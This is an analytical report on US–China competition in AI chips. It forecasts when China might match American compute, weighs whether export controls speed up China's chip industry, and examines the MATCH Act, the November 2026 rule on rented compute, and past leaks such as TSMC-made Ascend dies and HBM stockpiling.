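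A replacement for EUV could make this scenario less bleak for China. CSIS points out that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because they expected light-based methods to reach their limit, but those methods kept improving. EUV could similarly defy expectations and lose its place at the frontier. On the podcast, Patel said a simple, easily scaled replacement was very unlikely.

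Dates in the second half of each range are more plausible than dates in the first half, because even the early scenario would require China to build EUV machines very quickly. If ASML adds 100 machines a year after 2030, its customers will have about 2,100 by 2044. Europe 2031 assumes that half of all EUV capacity goes to AI chips, which would be 1,050 machines. To match that with EUV alone, China would have to build an average of about 95 machines a year from 2033, all as productive as ASML's, and use every one for AI. ASML made only about 70 in 2026, after roughly a decade of shipping them.

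The growth factors also cannot hold forever. Doubling every year for 11 years would multiply China's output about 2,000 times. Both sides would slow down, but the formula gives the same date as long as the ratio between their growth factors stays the same.

### Ways the leader could fall back

China would reach parity much sooner if American growth stopped or reversed.

**A war or blockade over Taiwan** could close the gap. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips there. Patel estimated that without Taiwan, the world outside China would add only 10 to 20 GW of AI chips a year by 2030 instead of hundreds. Moving TSMC's engineers abroad would not solve the problem quickly, because they would need new factories, and chipmaking machines contain chips made in Taiwan.

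If American output fell by 90 percent in 2030, the ratio of American to Chinese output would drop from 25 to 2.5. China would reach parity in output in a little over a year if its own output kept doubling and American output did not recover. Matching the American stock of chips would take longer, because data centres would keep the chips they already had. If each side's stock equalled two years of its output before the fall, China would need about five years to catch up. Both estimates assume that Chinese factories keep growing during a war, although they still depend on ASML's machines and on Japanese parts.

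In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would have more AI computing power than any other country because electricity, rather than chips, was becoming the main limit. He expected China to generate about three times as much electricity as the United States that year, according to the market news site investingLive. He did not say when China would take the lead.

A power shortage would slow the growth of usable computing power in the United States, but it would not by itself make China's output equal to America's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the AI chips Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 needed over 10 GW, about twice as much as New York City uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt every week in 2030. But Patel considers power much easier to expand than chip production. Companies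 can install their own gas turbines, and Amazon has built data centres in eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two or three years. If the American grid could not keep up, companies could also put their chips in allied countries.

The gap could close if American companies cut investment because AI doesn't earn enough to justify the spending. Patel thinks China could then overtake the United States, because it would keep building a complete domestic supply chain. If American output stayed flat for three years while China's doubled each year, a 25-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

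The memory industry shows how long such a slump can last. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. When demand recovered, they needed at least two years to build new ones, so Patel does not expect much new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. However, a slump in AI would also hurt Chinese developers, and China would gain only if its government was as patient as it has been with CXMT and kept paying for chips that companies could not use profitably.

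**An agreed slowdown.** The United States and China might agree to limit AI development because they consider it dangerous. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for strict chip controls but calls an international framework preferable to a race. The effect on parity would depend on the terms. A limit on large training runs would leave China free to build more chips, and if the United States stopped expanding while China continued, a four-year lag would disappear after four years. Freezing each country's hardware at its existing level would preserve the American lead, while setting the same limit for both would produce parity.

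**The gap could also close if the American-led coalition split.** Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, because China has both a protected home market and huge production capacity. Demand at home lets Chinese firms cut costs and pay for larger factories. If allied governments stopped cooperating, the American side could lose part of its output and the customers that pay for its growth.

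### Published forecasts

Very few people have published a date for parity in AI hardware, and none of the forecasts below covers all five measures.

The AI Futures Project gives the most explicit dates. It expected the American lead to shrink to almost nothing in 2030 if the controls were weakly enforced, and to last until 2035 and beyond if they were strongly enforced. These dates refer to the lead in AI generally, although the argument behind them is mostly about chips. For hardware, 2030 now looks too early for a near-zero lead, given how little Huawei is likely to produce by then. The group also forecast when China could become self-sufficient. It thought China would have a complete domestic chip supply chain in 2030 at the earliest, and that strict controls on machines and components could delay this until 2035 to 2040.

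A newer projection from the same group, which Europe 2031 uses, is more cautious. In it, the United States has 87 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and China has 11 percent. By the end of the decade, the shares are 84 percent and almost 16 percent, so the US-to-China ratio falls from about 8 to about 5. If the ratio kept falling at that pace, the formula would give parity in about 2046. The projection counts chips by location, so China's share includes imported chips.

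Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in computing power while it catches up in chip production. China reportedly estimates that catching up will take ten years, which would be the mid-2030s. That is earlier than in any scenario above except those with a shock to the American side.

Forecasting platforms mostly ask about narrower milestones:

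- In Metaculus' *Chinese process node advancement by 2030?* (2023), forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of Chinese volume production at 3 nm or below before 2030, and 49 percent at 2 nm or below. A list on the site in June 2026 showed lower figures, 75 and 44 percent.
- As of June 2026, Metaculus' *Chinese foundry with ≥20% of semi market?* showed a 53 percent chance that a Chinese foundry will reach a fifth of the world market before 2033. A foundry could do this mainly with older types of chips.
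- A related question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, showed a 19 percent chance that SMIC will make chips that outcompete TSMC's by the end of 2033.

The forecasts about process nodes are hard to reconcile with the evidence on transistor density. SMIC's next process will still be far less dense than TSMC's N3P, although SMIC could call a later process "3 nm" without matching the density of TSMC's 3 nm process.

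The forecasting question that comes closest to measuring parity in computing power is Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024). Only 17 forecasters answered, and they gave a 25 percent chance. China could also have the largest model without matching the United States in computing power, because a Chinese laboratory could train it on rented chips or by concentrating its own chips on that model.

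Even Patel, who has some of the best data on chip supply, declined to give a date, saying the error bars for 2035 were too large for a useful estimate. But he sees no reason why China could not catch up if AI develops slowly enough.

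## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

How soon China reaches parity depends mainly on how much faster its output grows than America's. Critics argue that export controls bring parity nearer by making China's chip industry grow faster. The evidence partly supports them, since Chinese chip designers and toolmakers have won customers that foreign firms lost. But the bans on chipmaking machines have probably delayed Chinese factories by more years than the extra customers will save.

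### The case that controls backfire

The argument has four steps:

1. A ban takes away the foreign product that Chinese companies would rather have bought.
2. Those companies buy from domestic makers instead, which gives the makers revenue and detailed complaints about what does not work.
3. The domestic makers improve, because they can pay for more research and because they get better at production with practice.
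4. Foreign makers lose Chinese income that used to pay for their own research, so the frontier advances more slowly.

Economists call improvement through practice "learning by doing." A foundry inspects the chips that fail, finds the cause and fixes it, so it has to make many bad chips before it can make mostly good ones. As a rule of thumb, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time a company's total production to date doubles. If that percentage is 20, a company that goes from 100,000 chips to 800,000 doubles its total three times and cuts its cost per chip by about half (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). A leader that has already made 10 million chips would need to reach 80 million for the same saving. A newcomer can therefore learn quickly, but only if somebody buys its early, inferior chips, and a ban on better chips provides those buyers.

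Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the controls. He says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out, and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants", according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He has also called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that former White House official Chris McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huang has a lot of money at stake, since Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion when Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

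Toolmakers have a similar interest. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of revenue at Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Hindustan Times points out that this income helps pay for the research that keeps these firms ahead of Chinese rivals.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) has made the argument repeatedly. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* holds that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. ITIF's Daniel Castro, in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Tech Policy Press), names Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls because it has used its protected home market to expand research and production. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China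 can backfire* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends letting American firms sell chips to China.

### Beijing's own push against foreign chips

Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, dates the effort to 2014, when Beijing set up a national fund for chip factories, toolmakers and designers (FDD 2025). The Made in China 2025 plan then set self-sufficiency in chips as an official goal.

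The size of the state's investments suggests that the controls strengthened an existing policy. According to ITIF, Beijing put 139 billion yuan into the first national fund in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) into the third in 2024. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The historian Chris Miller estimates that Chinese governments at all levels have in total spent about as much every year since 2014 as the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chipmaking.

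CSIS describes a similar sequence. The first rounds of chip controls raised some prices in China and forced companies to cut staff. The government then began an all-out effort to build every part of the supply chain at home.

Beijing itself has also kept foreign chips out. In July 2025 Washington reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Much the same happened in 2026 with the more powerful H200. By the time Nvidia won permission to sell it, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips.

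Critics of the controls can argue that Beijing could turn Nvidia away only because the controls had given Huawei several years to grow. Supporters can argue that Beijing would have protected Huawei anyway, as soon as its chips were good enough. Beijing wanted domestic chips all along, but the controls probably sped up the shift by making imports look unreliable sooner. Whichever view is right, American firms can keep China dependent on their chips only if Beijing lets companies buy them.

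### Who gains and who goes short

A control helps the Chinese firms that compete with the banned product and hurts the Chinese firms that use it:

| Banned product | Chinese firms that gain customers | Chinese firms that go short |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Designers such as Huawei and Cambricon | AI developers |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT and XMC | Huawei and other designers |
| Chipmaking machines | Toolmakers such as Shanghai Aishengna | SMIC, CXMT and their customers |

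A ban on chips alone would help China's industry the most, because Huawei would have guaranteed customers and SMIC could buy the best chipmaking machines to serve them. With a ban on machines as well, Huawei still has the customers but cannot make enough chips. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a contest among Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and others to replace Nvidia. Most of these designers need the same advanced production lines at SMIC, which are nearly full. More orders can raise SMIC's prices and profits, but they cannot raise its output much until it gets more machines.

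Full factories also limit learning by doing, because a foundry without spare capacity cannot process more wafers to learn from. That may help explain why SMIC's defect density seems to have barely improved since early 2025.

Huawei's protected market is also limited to China. By mid-2025, AI Frontiers had identified only one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 processors in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

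The two sides disagree much less about controls on chipmaking tools than about controls on chips. ITIF opposes broad chip bans but wants to keep the allied controls on advanced tools, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish."

China can learn as much from buying chipmaking machines as from being denied them. SMIC's engineers would learn how to use EUV by running ASML's machines, and Chinese toolmakers could study the machines, as they already do with older models. AI Frontiers argues that if the Dutch had allowed the 2019 sale, SMIC would probably have bought many more EUV machines and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

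However, a stricter ban could spread knowledge of the machines already in China. The proposed MATCH Act would stop ASML from servicing some of them. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times, expects the machines would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could take them apart, study their data and hire the ASML staff who used to maintain them.

### Market shares and output since the controls began

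Nvidia is losing much of its market share in China. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, and expects Nvidia's share to fall to about 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50 percent. Such figures are uncertain, and Hutong Research puts Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 percent. ABC News reports that demand in China still exceeds supply, so Huawei's higher share does not mean that it has replaced the missing Nvidia chips.

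Chinese toolmakers have gained more slowly. Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. For every dollar that Chinese factories spent on foreign tools, they spent about 11 cents on domestic ones in 2021 and about 33 cents in 2026. If that ratio kept tripling every five years, Chinese toolmakers would have half the market in 2031 and three-quarters in 2036.

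However, an average share is a poor measure of progress on the machines that are hardest to make. Chinese firms are only starting to make immersion DUV machines, and none sells an EUV machine. Bernstein's figures also cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of subsidies.

Huawei's output has risen after each round of controls, but much of the increase depended on foreign parts:

| Control | Huawei's AI chips afterwards |
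|---|---|
| 2020: Huawei loses access to TSMC | By 2022, SMIC makes the Ascend 910B, a slight improvement on the 910 that TSMC made in 2019 |
| 2022 and 2023: bans on AI chips and machines | About 800,000 chips in 2025, many with dies from TSMC and most with foreign memory |
| December 2024: ban on HBM | About 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which half use slower memory and a third use foreign HBM |

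Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC gave SMIC an important customer and valuable experience, but it took about two years and left Huawei with a chip only slightly better than the one it had in 2019. In the meantime, Nvidia introduced the A100 and the H100.

American officials have also underestimated Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of what Epoch AI now considers most likely. However, fast growth after a ban does not show that the ban caused it. Chinese demand for AI was also growing quickly, and Huawei would probably have made more chips if it had kept its access to TSMC.

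### What happens to companies that lose a supplier

Economists try to isolate the effect of controls by comparing companies that a control hit with similar companies that it missed. The clearest evidence that controls can backfire comes from a 2007 American rule on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS drafted a list of 77 products but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

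The rule cut the first group's imports of the controlled goods from the United States by about 90 percent. The group's imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The group's research spending rose by 49 percent and its patent applications by 41 percent. Among the Chinese companies that supplied the group with the controlled goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

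The comparison is good but imperfect. BIS chose which products to drop partly based on their military usefulness, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. State money for military technology could explain some of the extra research, although Liu and colleagues found the response mainly in firms the state did not own. The change among suppliers was also smaller than the patent figures imply, since the chance a supplier applied for any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

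Studies of the Entity List, which names firms that American exporters cannot supply without a licence, give less support to critics who say the controls speed up China's chip industry. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that listed Chinese firms produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. The effect was smaller for firms that already had many patents. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), using data from 2015 to 2022, found no increase in research spending at listed firms, even though the most strictly controlled ones received more state support.

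Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) help reconcile these results in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*. They used patent citations to trace which firms build on whose technology. Listed firms, and the firms that build on their work, became less profitable and less innovative. But the firms whose technology the listed firms use became more productive and did more original research. In the chip industry, that would mean controls on SMIC hurt SMIC but help Chinese toolmakers.

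*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), found the same shift in suppliers. Listed Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed. Their existing suppliers in other foreign countries also earned more. For instance, Chinese firms bought more of ASML's machines until the Dutch government restricted those sales as well. This suggests that controls are most likely to backfire when one country imposes them alone, because the target can buy elsewhere while it builds its own industry.

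None of these studies measures how far the Chinese firms trailed the world's best. More patents can mean that companies are spending money to reinvent what they used to buy. Han and colleagues found that Chinese firms in sectors with weaker links to American technology patented more but had lower profits and productivity.

### The rare-earth precedent

In 2010, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics. Prices outside China rose by factors of 10 to 45 and stayed high for about five years. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how much each industry needed these metals and how easily it could replace them. They then compared patents and exports in more and less exposed industries.

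Companies outside China responded by patenting many more ways to use less of the metals or replace them. In industries there that were one standard deviation more exposed than average, yearly export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to others between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018. The same industries had no such gain in China, where the metals remained plentiful. In the study's economic model, the restrictions hurt foreign industries while technology stays fixed, but can backfire once companies have time to innovate. They are most likely to backfire when an industry depends heavily on the input, cannot easily replace it, and can direct a lot of research towards using it more efficiently.

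Chinese AI companies have responded to the chip shortage in a similar way. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's cheap models to better memory management and synthetic data. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR to work without HBM. These innovations reduce how much hardware Chinese firms need, but they do not bring China closer to matching the United States in hardware.

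The comparison between rare earths and chipmaking machines is weaker. Foreign companies could still buy rare earths, though at high prices, while SMIC cannot buy an EUV machine at all. Many of the companies that needed rare earths, such as Toyota and Hitachi, were also already among the world's best at what they made. SMIC has to catch up with the leading chipmakers while also working around the lack of an EUV machine.

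### Does lost income slow American research?

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American chipmakers lost the entire Chinese market. ITIF estimates that the lost revenue would reduce their research spending by about 24 percent, or $14 billion. This is an extreme case, because the present controls still allow trade in many ordinary chips.

Crosignani and colleagues measured the effect of actual controls. They studied what happened to American suppliers when BIS listed one of their Chinese customers:

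- Share prices fell by an abnormal 2.5 percent within 20 days. That came to about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 of them.
- Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar exporters.
- Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.
- The suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere in the next three years to replace the lost ones.

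These losses are substantial, but the stable investment suggests that most companies kept their long-term plans. Research spending may have changed differently, and the data on company finances end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips. In 2026 a memory shortage limits how many chips Nvidia can make, so it can sell most of the chips China doesn't buy to other customers. Lost sales are a more serious problem for toolmakers that still get a fifth or more of their revenue from China.

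Selling chipmaking machines to China could also reduce research in the West. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received EUV machines, Western chipmakers would have expected SMIC to drive down their profits and would have invested less. This has already happened with older types of chips, for which Chinese factories could buy the machines they needed.

### How much faster would China have to grow?

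A control brings parity sooner only if the faster growth that follows saves China more years than it first lost. Suppose China would close the gap in N years without a control, and the control keeps it from gaining any ground for D years. To still reach parity on the original date, China must then close the gap N / (N − D) times as fast, with the gap measured as the logarithm of the US-to-China ratio. If D is as large as N, China can't reach parity by that date however fast it grows afterward.

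Take the earlier example of a 25-fold gap that closes in 11.2 years, with China's output doubling and American output growing by half each year. The table shows how fast China's output would have to grow after a delay to catch up on the same date:

| Years lost to the control | Years left | Chinese growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 2.0× |
| 1 | 10.2 | 2.1× |
| 3 | 8.2 | 2.2× |
| 5 | 6.2 | 2.5× |
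| 8 | 3.2 | 4.1× |
| 10 | 1.2 | 22× |

Suppose the control sets China back five years, and its growth then rises from 2 to 2.25 times a year. China would need about eight more years to reach parity, three fewer than at the old rate, so the control would still delay parity by almost two years.

China could plausibly make up for a short delay. Huawei lost about two years when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC, and a small increase in growth over the next decade would make up that time.

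The loss of EUV machines is much harder to make up. If SMIC had received its first machine in 2019 and spent four years learning to use it, it could have reached volume production with EUV by 2023. Even if China's own EUV project goes very well, volume production is unlikely before 2033. SMIC has kept improving in the meantime through multipatterning, so the ban has set it back less than ten years. But even if the loss is only five years, China's output would have to grow 2.5-fold a year afterwards to catch up. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in the late 2020s, growth is only about twofold a year.

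A ban on finished chips does not directly delay parity in output, because imported chips don't count as Chinese output. If the extra customers raised the growth of China's chip output from 2 to 2.1 times a year, parity in output would come about a year and a half sooner. If Nvidia's lost income also slowed the growth of American output from 1.5 to 1.45 times a year, parity would come about another year sooner. The ban would also leave Chinese AI companies with fewer chips in the meantime, widening the gap in stock and access. The ban's effect on output is probably small while SMIC and CXMT cannot make enough chips and memory for their existing customers. That effect would grow if China got more chipmaking machines, so a chip ban is most likely to backfire when the controls on those machines are weak.

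## What would the strictest workable controls be, and what would still get through?

The strictest controls the United States and its allies could plausibly carry out would stop nearly all sales of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, most rentals of large clusters abroad, and all new sales of immersion DUV machines. They would also deny foreign parts to Chinese toolmakers and make it harder to maintain the machines already in China. This would close most of the leaks that have supplied Huawei. China would still have at least 340 DUV machines, the people who know how to run them, and a chip industry that has done more with old equipment than many experts expected.

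### The package, layer by layer

Controls on finished products can take effect within months, but controls on what is used to make them take years, because factories keep running on what they already have.

| Layer | In force in December 2026 | What the strictest workable version adds | Who must cooperate | When it would bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Ban on anything above the H200, which needs a licence | No H200 licences, and location checks on chips abroad | Countries that import and resell chips | Within months |
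| Rented computing power | Licence needed above about 750 H100s | Refusal of most licences | Data-centre operators and host countries | From February 2027 |
| Memory | Ban on HBM since December 2024 | Closer checks on distributors | South Korea | Already biting |
| Chipmaking machines | Ban on EUV, limits on the more capable DUV machines | Ban on all immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | After about three years |
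| Components | Limits mainly on American parts | Ban on supplying Chinese toolmakers | Germany, Japan, Netherlands | As stocks of parts run out |
| Maintenance | Ban on American companies only | The same limits for Dutch and Japanese companies | Netherlands, Japan | After one to several years |

Washington can ban finished chips without much help, because American companies design the ones China most wants. The strictest version would refuse every licence for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, is less strict. It would block chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A stricter regime could also lower the performance limit, since Eastland reports that weaker chips still brought Nvidia $2.4 billion from China in the quarter that ended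 in October 2026.

Stopping chip smuggling requires knowing where chips end up. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its processors must install software that can report where the processors are.

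A complete ban on chip exports to China would quickly reduce its share of the world's AI computing power, because the total is growing so fast. The world's stock tripled in 2025. At that pace, a country that added none would lose two-thirds of its share in a year. China can add chips it makes itself, but in 2026 its output is only a few percent of the coalition's.

The ban on HBM is already so strict on paper that little could be added to it. Huawei now uses ordinary memory in half of its AI chips, but banning that would achieve little because CXMT makes it in large quantities. Controls could slow China's own HBM production more by limiting CXMT's supply of machines.

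### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy at home. A rule in force since 19 November closes most of that gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

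The rule regulates renting indirectly, through the chips in the data centre. A company needs a licence to export or transfer AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is covered.

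"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s (12,000,000 / 16,000). Nvidia's newer B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so the threshold is about 220 B300s, or roughly three racks.

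The threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work among themselves. To supply the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rented in 2026 without a licence, operators would need about 1,600 separate sites, each just below the threshold.

The rule can also apply to chips that left the United States years ago. If a foreign data centre starts using them for large Chinese customers, the operator needs a licence at that point. National Law Review (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and cannot go ahead with an export if the operator will not provide enough information.

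Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies building data centres in those countries don't need this licence if they file monthly reports, but they still need one to serve large Chinese customers.

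A stricter version of the rule could close several gaps. BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial, so the rule's effect depends on how many BIS approves. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, is exempt after a filing. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows.

The legal basis for the controls could also be firmer. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the status of earlier data centres contestable. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote access. Officials could then regulate renting directly instead of relying on their power over chips.

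### Machines and the MATCH Act

The main proposal for controlling chipmaking machines is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. It would also bar the factories of certain named Chinese companies from buying other controlled equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists five: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC and the foundry Hua Hong. The Commerce Department already restricts some of them, but it can grant licences and has to judge each new affiliate separately. The act would cover subsidiaries automatically.

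Sponsors want a countrywide ban because officials cannot easily control what a machine does after delivery. SMIC, for example, can use the same kind of DUV machine for car chips and for Huawei's processors. But the ban would also hit chips unrelated to AI. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* warns that the ban would tighten the supply of older chips and memory when memory prices are already soaring.

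The act gives allied governments a period to adopt equivalent controls. If they do not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies' machines. The Senate version allows 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The proposed House version allows 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60 (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the Senate version's deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. The House version's deadline would fall at the end of August, or in late October with the full extension.

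Baumgartner's text would also remove the legal obstacle American officials met in 2019, when ASML's EUV machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale. It would cover machines with any American content, as well as machines containing chips made with American technology. The second group probably includes every modern lithography machine.

A ban on new machines would take years to reduce production, because Chinese factories have prepared for it. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines to keep expanding for three years, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If so, a ban would begin to constrain new memory factories in about 2029 or 2030.

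The strictest package would also cover hybrid bonders, the machines Huawei needs to stack layers of logic. Current controls do not cover most of them, and Besi, a leading maker, is Dutch. Baumgartner's text could allow this, since it requires officials to review the list of controlled equipment every year.

However, the same text limits how long a control can last. Except for a fixed minimum list that includes immersion DUV, equipment can be controlled only if China does not make something comparable in large quantities. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes Chinese etching and deposition tools as at or near the level that advanced chips require, so controls on some equipment of those types could end fairly soon. The whole section would expire five years after it became law.

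### Components and maintenance

Chinese toolmakers gain customers when foreign machines are banned, but a ban on components could stop them from using foreign parts to serve those customers. Under Baumgartner's text, every Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment is a restricted facility, and officials must consider controls on parts such as optics, lasers, DUV light sources and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place.

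This layer could matter a lot for China's own immersion machines. The Financial Times reported that the leading one still depends on Zeiss lenses. If so, cutting them off would set back China's programme just as it tries to expand production. Germany's cooperation would be essential, because Zeiss and Trumpf, another key ASML supplier, are based there. Enforcement would be harder than for complete machines, since parts are smaller, more numerous and often have other uses.

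American and allied rules differ most on maintenance. The United States already bars its own toolmakers from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service equipment there, including machines they could no longer sell to those factories, and they keep full-time staff on site to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns.

Losing that help would hurt advanced production most. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* notes that multipatterning works machines harder and lets small errors accumulate, so the machines need regular adjustment. A factory making 28 nm chips could tolerate a slight misalignment that would ruin one of SMIC's most advanced wafers.

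Estimates of the damage vary widely. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the machines would be unusable within a year. IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action (2026), a group campaigning for the bill, says the bill could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years".

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and they could do the same work for a new employer. Parts would be a bigger problem, particularly the lasers that produce the light, since they wear out. At least one Chinese company makes replacements, but it is uncertain how well they would work in ASML's most capable machines.

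Whether Chinese toolmakers could keep up depends on how quickly existing machines break down. If 5 percent of 340 machines stopped working each year, China would lose 17 in the first year, fewer than the 20 it plans to build in 2027. If 20 percent stopped working, it would lose 68. Chinese machines are also less capable than ASML's, so 20 new ones would not fully replace 20 of ASML's. The Chinese government could protect AI chip production for a while by giving it the best machines and letting other chip production shrink.

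Congress has weakened the act's rule on servicing. The version that went before Congress in April required officials to refuse permission for servicing. By the end of that month, a committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) only required companies to apply for a licence, and Eastland reports the same change in the version now under negotiation. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a reporting clause in Baumgartner's text would have officials certify that they judge servicing requests by "the same standard", which could mean a presumption of denial, as for new equipment.

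A licence requirement may be better than a ban. It would let officials stop work at SMIC's most advanced factories while allowing it elsewhere, and ASML would keep some knowledge of what happens to its machines.

### What past controls let through

The three largest known leaks had different causes, and better enforcement would have prevented only some of them.

TSMC unknowingly made two million or more Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies. After losses in packaging, these were enough for about 750,000 working Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 600,000 H100 equivalents. That equals about two-thirds of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

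The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Rule, which presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removes two of the ways to overcome that presumption for chips from designers in China and certain other countries. Foundries are few and keep detailed records, so careful checks could largely prevent a repeat.

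China's purchases of foreign HBM before the December 2024 ban were mostly legal. If Huawei received 80 percent of that memory, as Epoch AI assumes, it got enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs. This figure can't be added to the one for the dies, because much of the memory went into chips made with those dies.

The timing of the ban made the leak much larger. BIS published its rules on 2 December but gave companies until 31 December to comply for certain items, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Samsung's shipments that month made up more than half of all the stacks China had bought. Without them, and with the same 80 percent share, Huawei would have had memory for about 560,000 fewer chips. Closing this leak would have required secrecy and an immediate start, but no additional inspectors.

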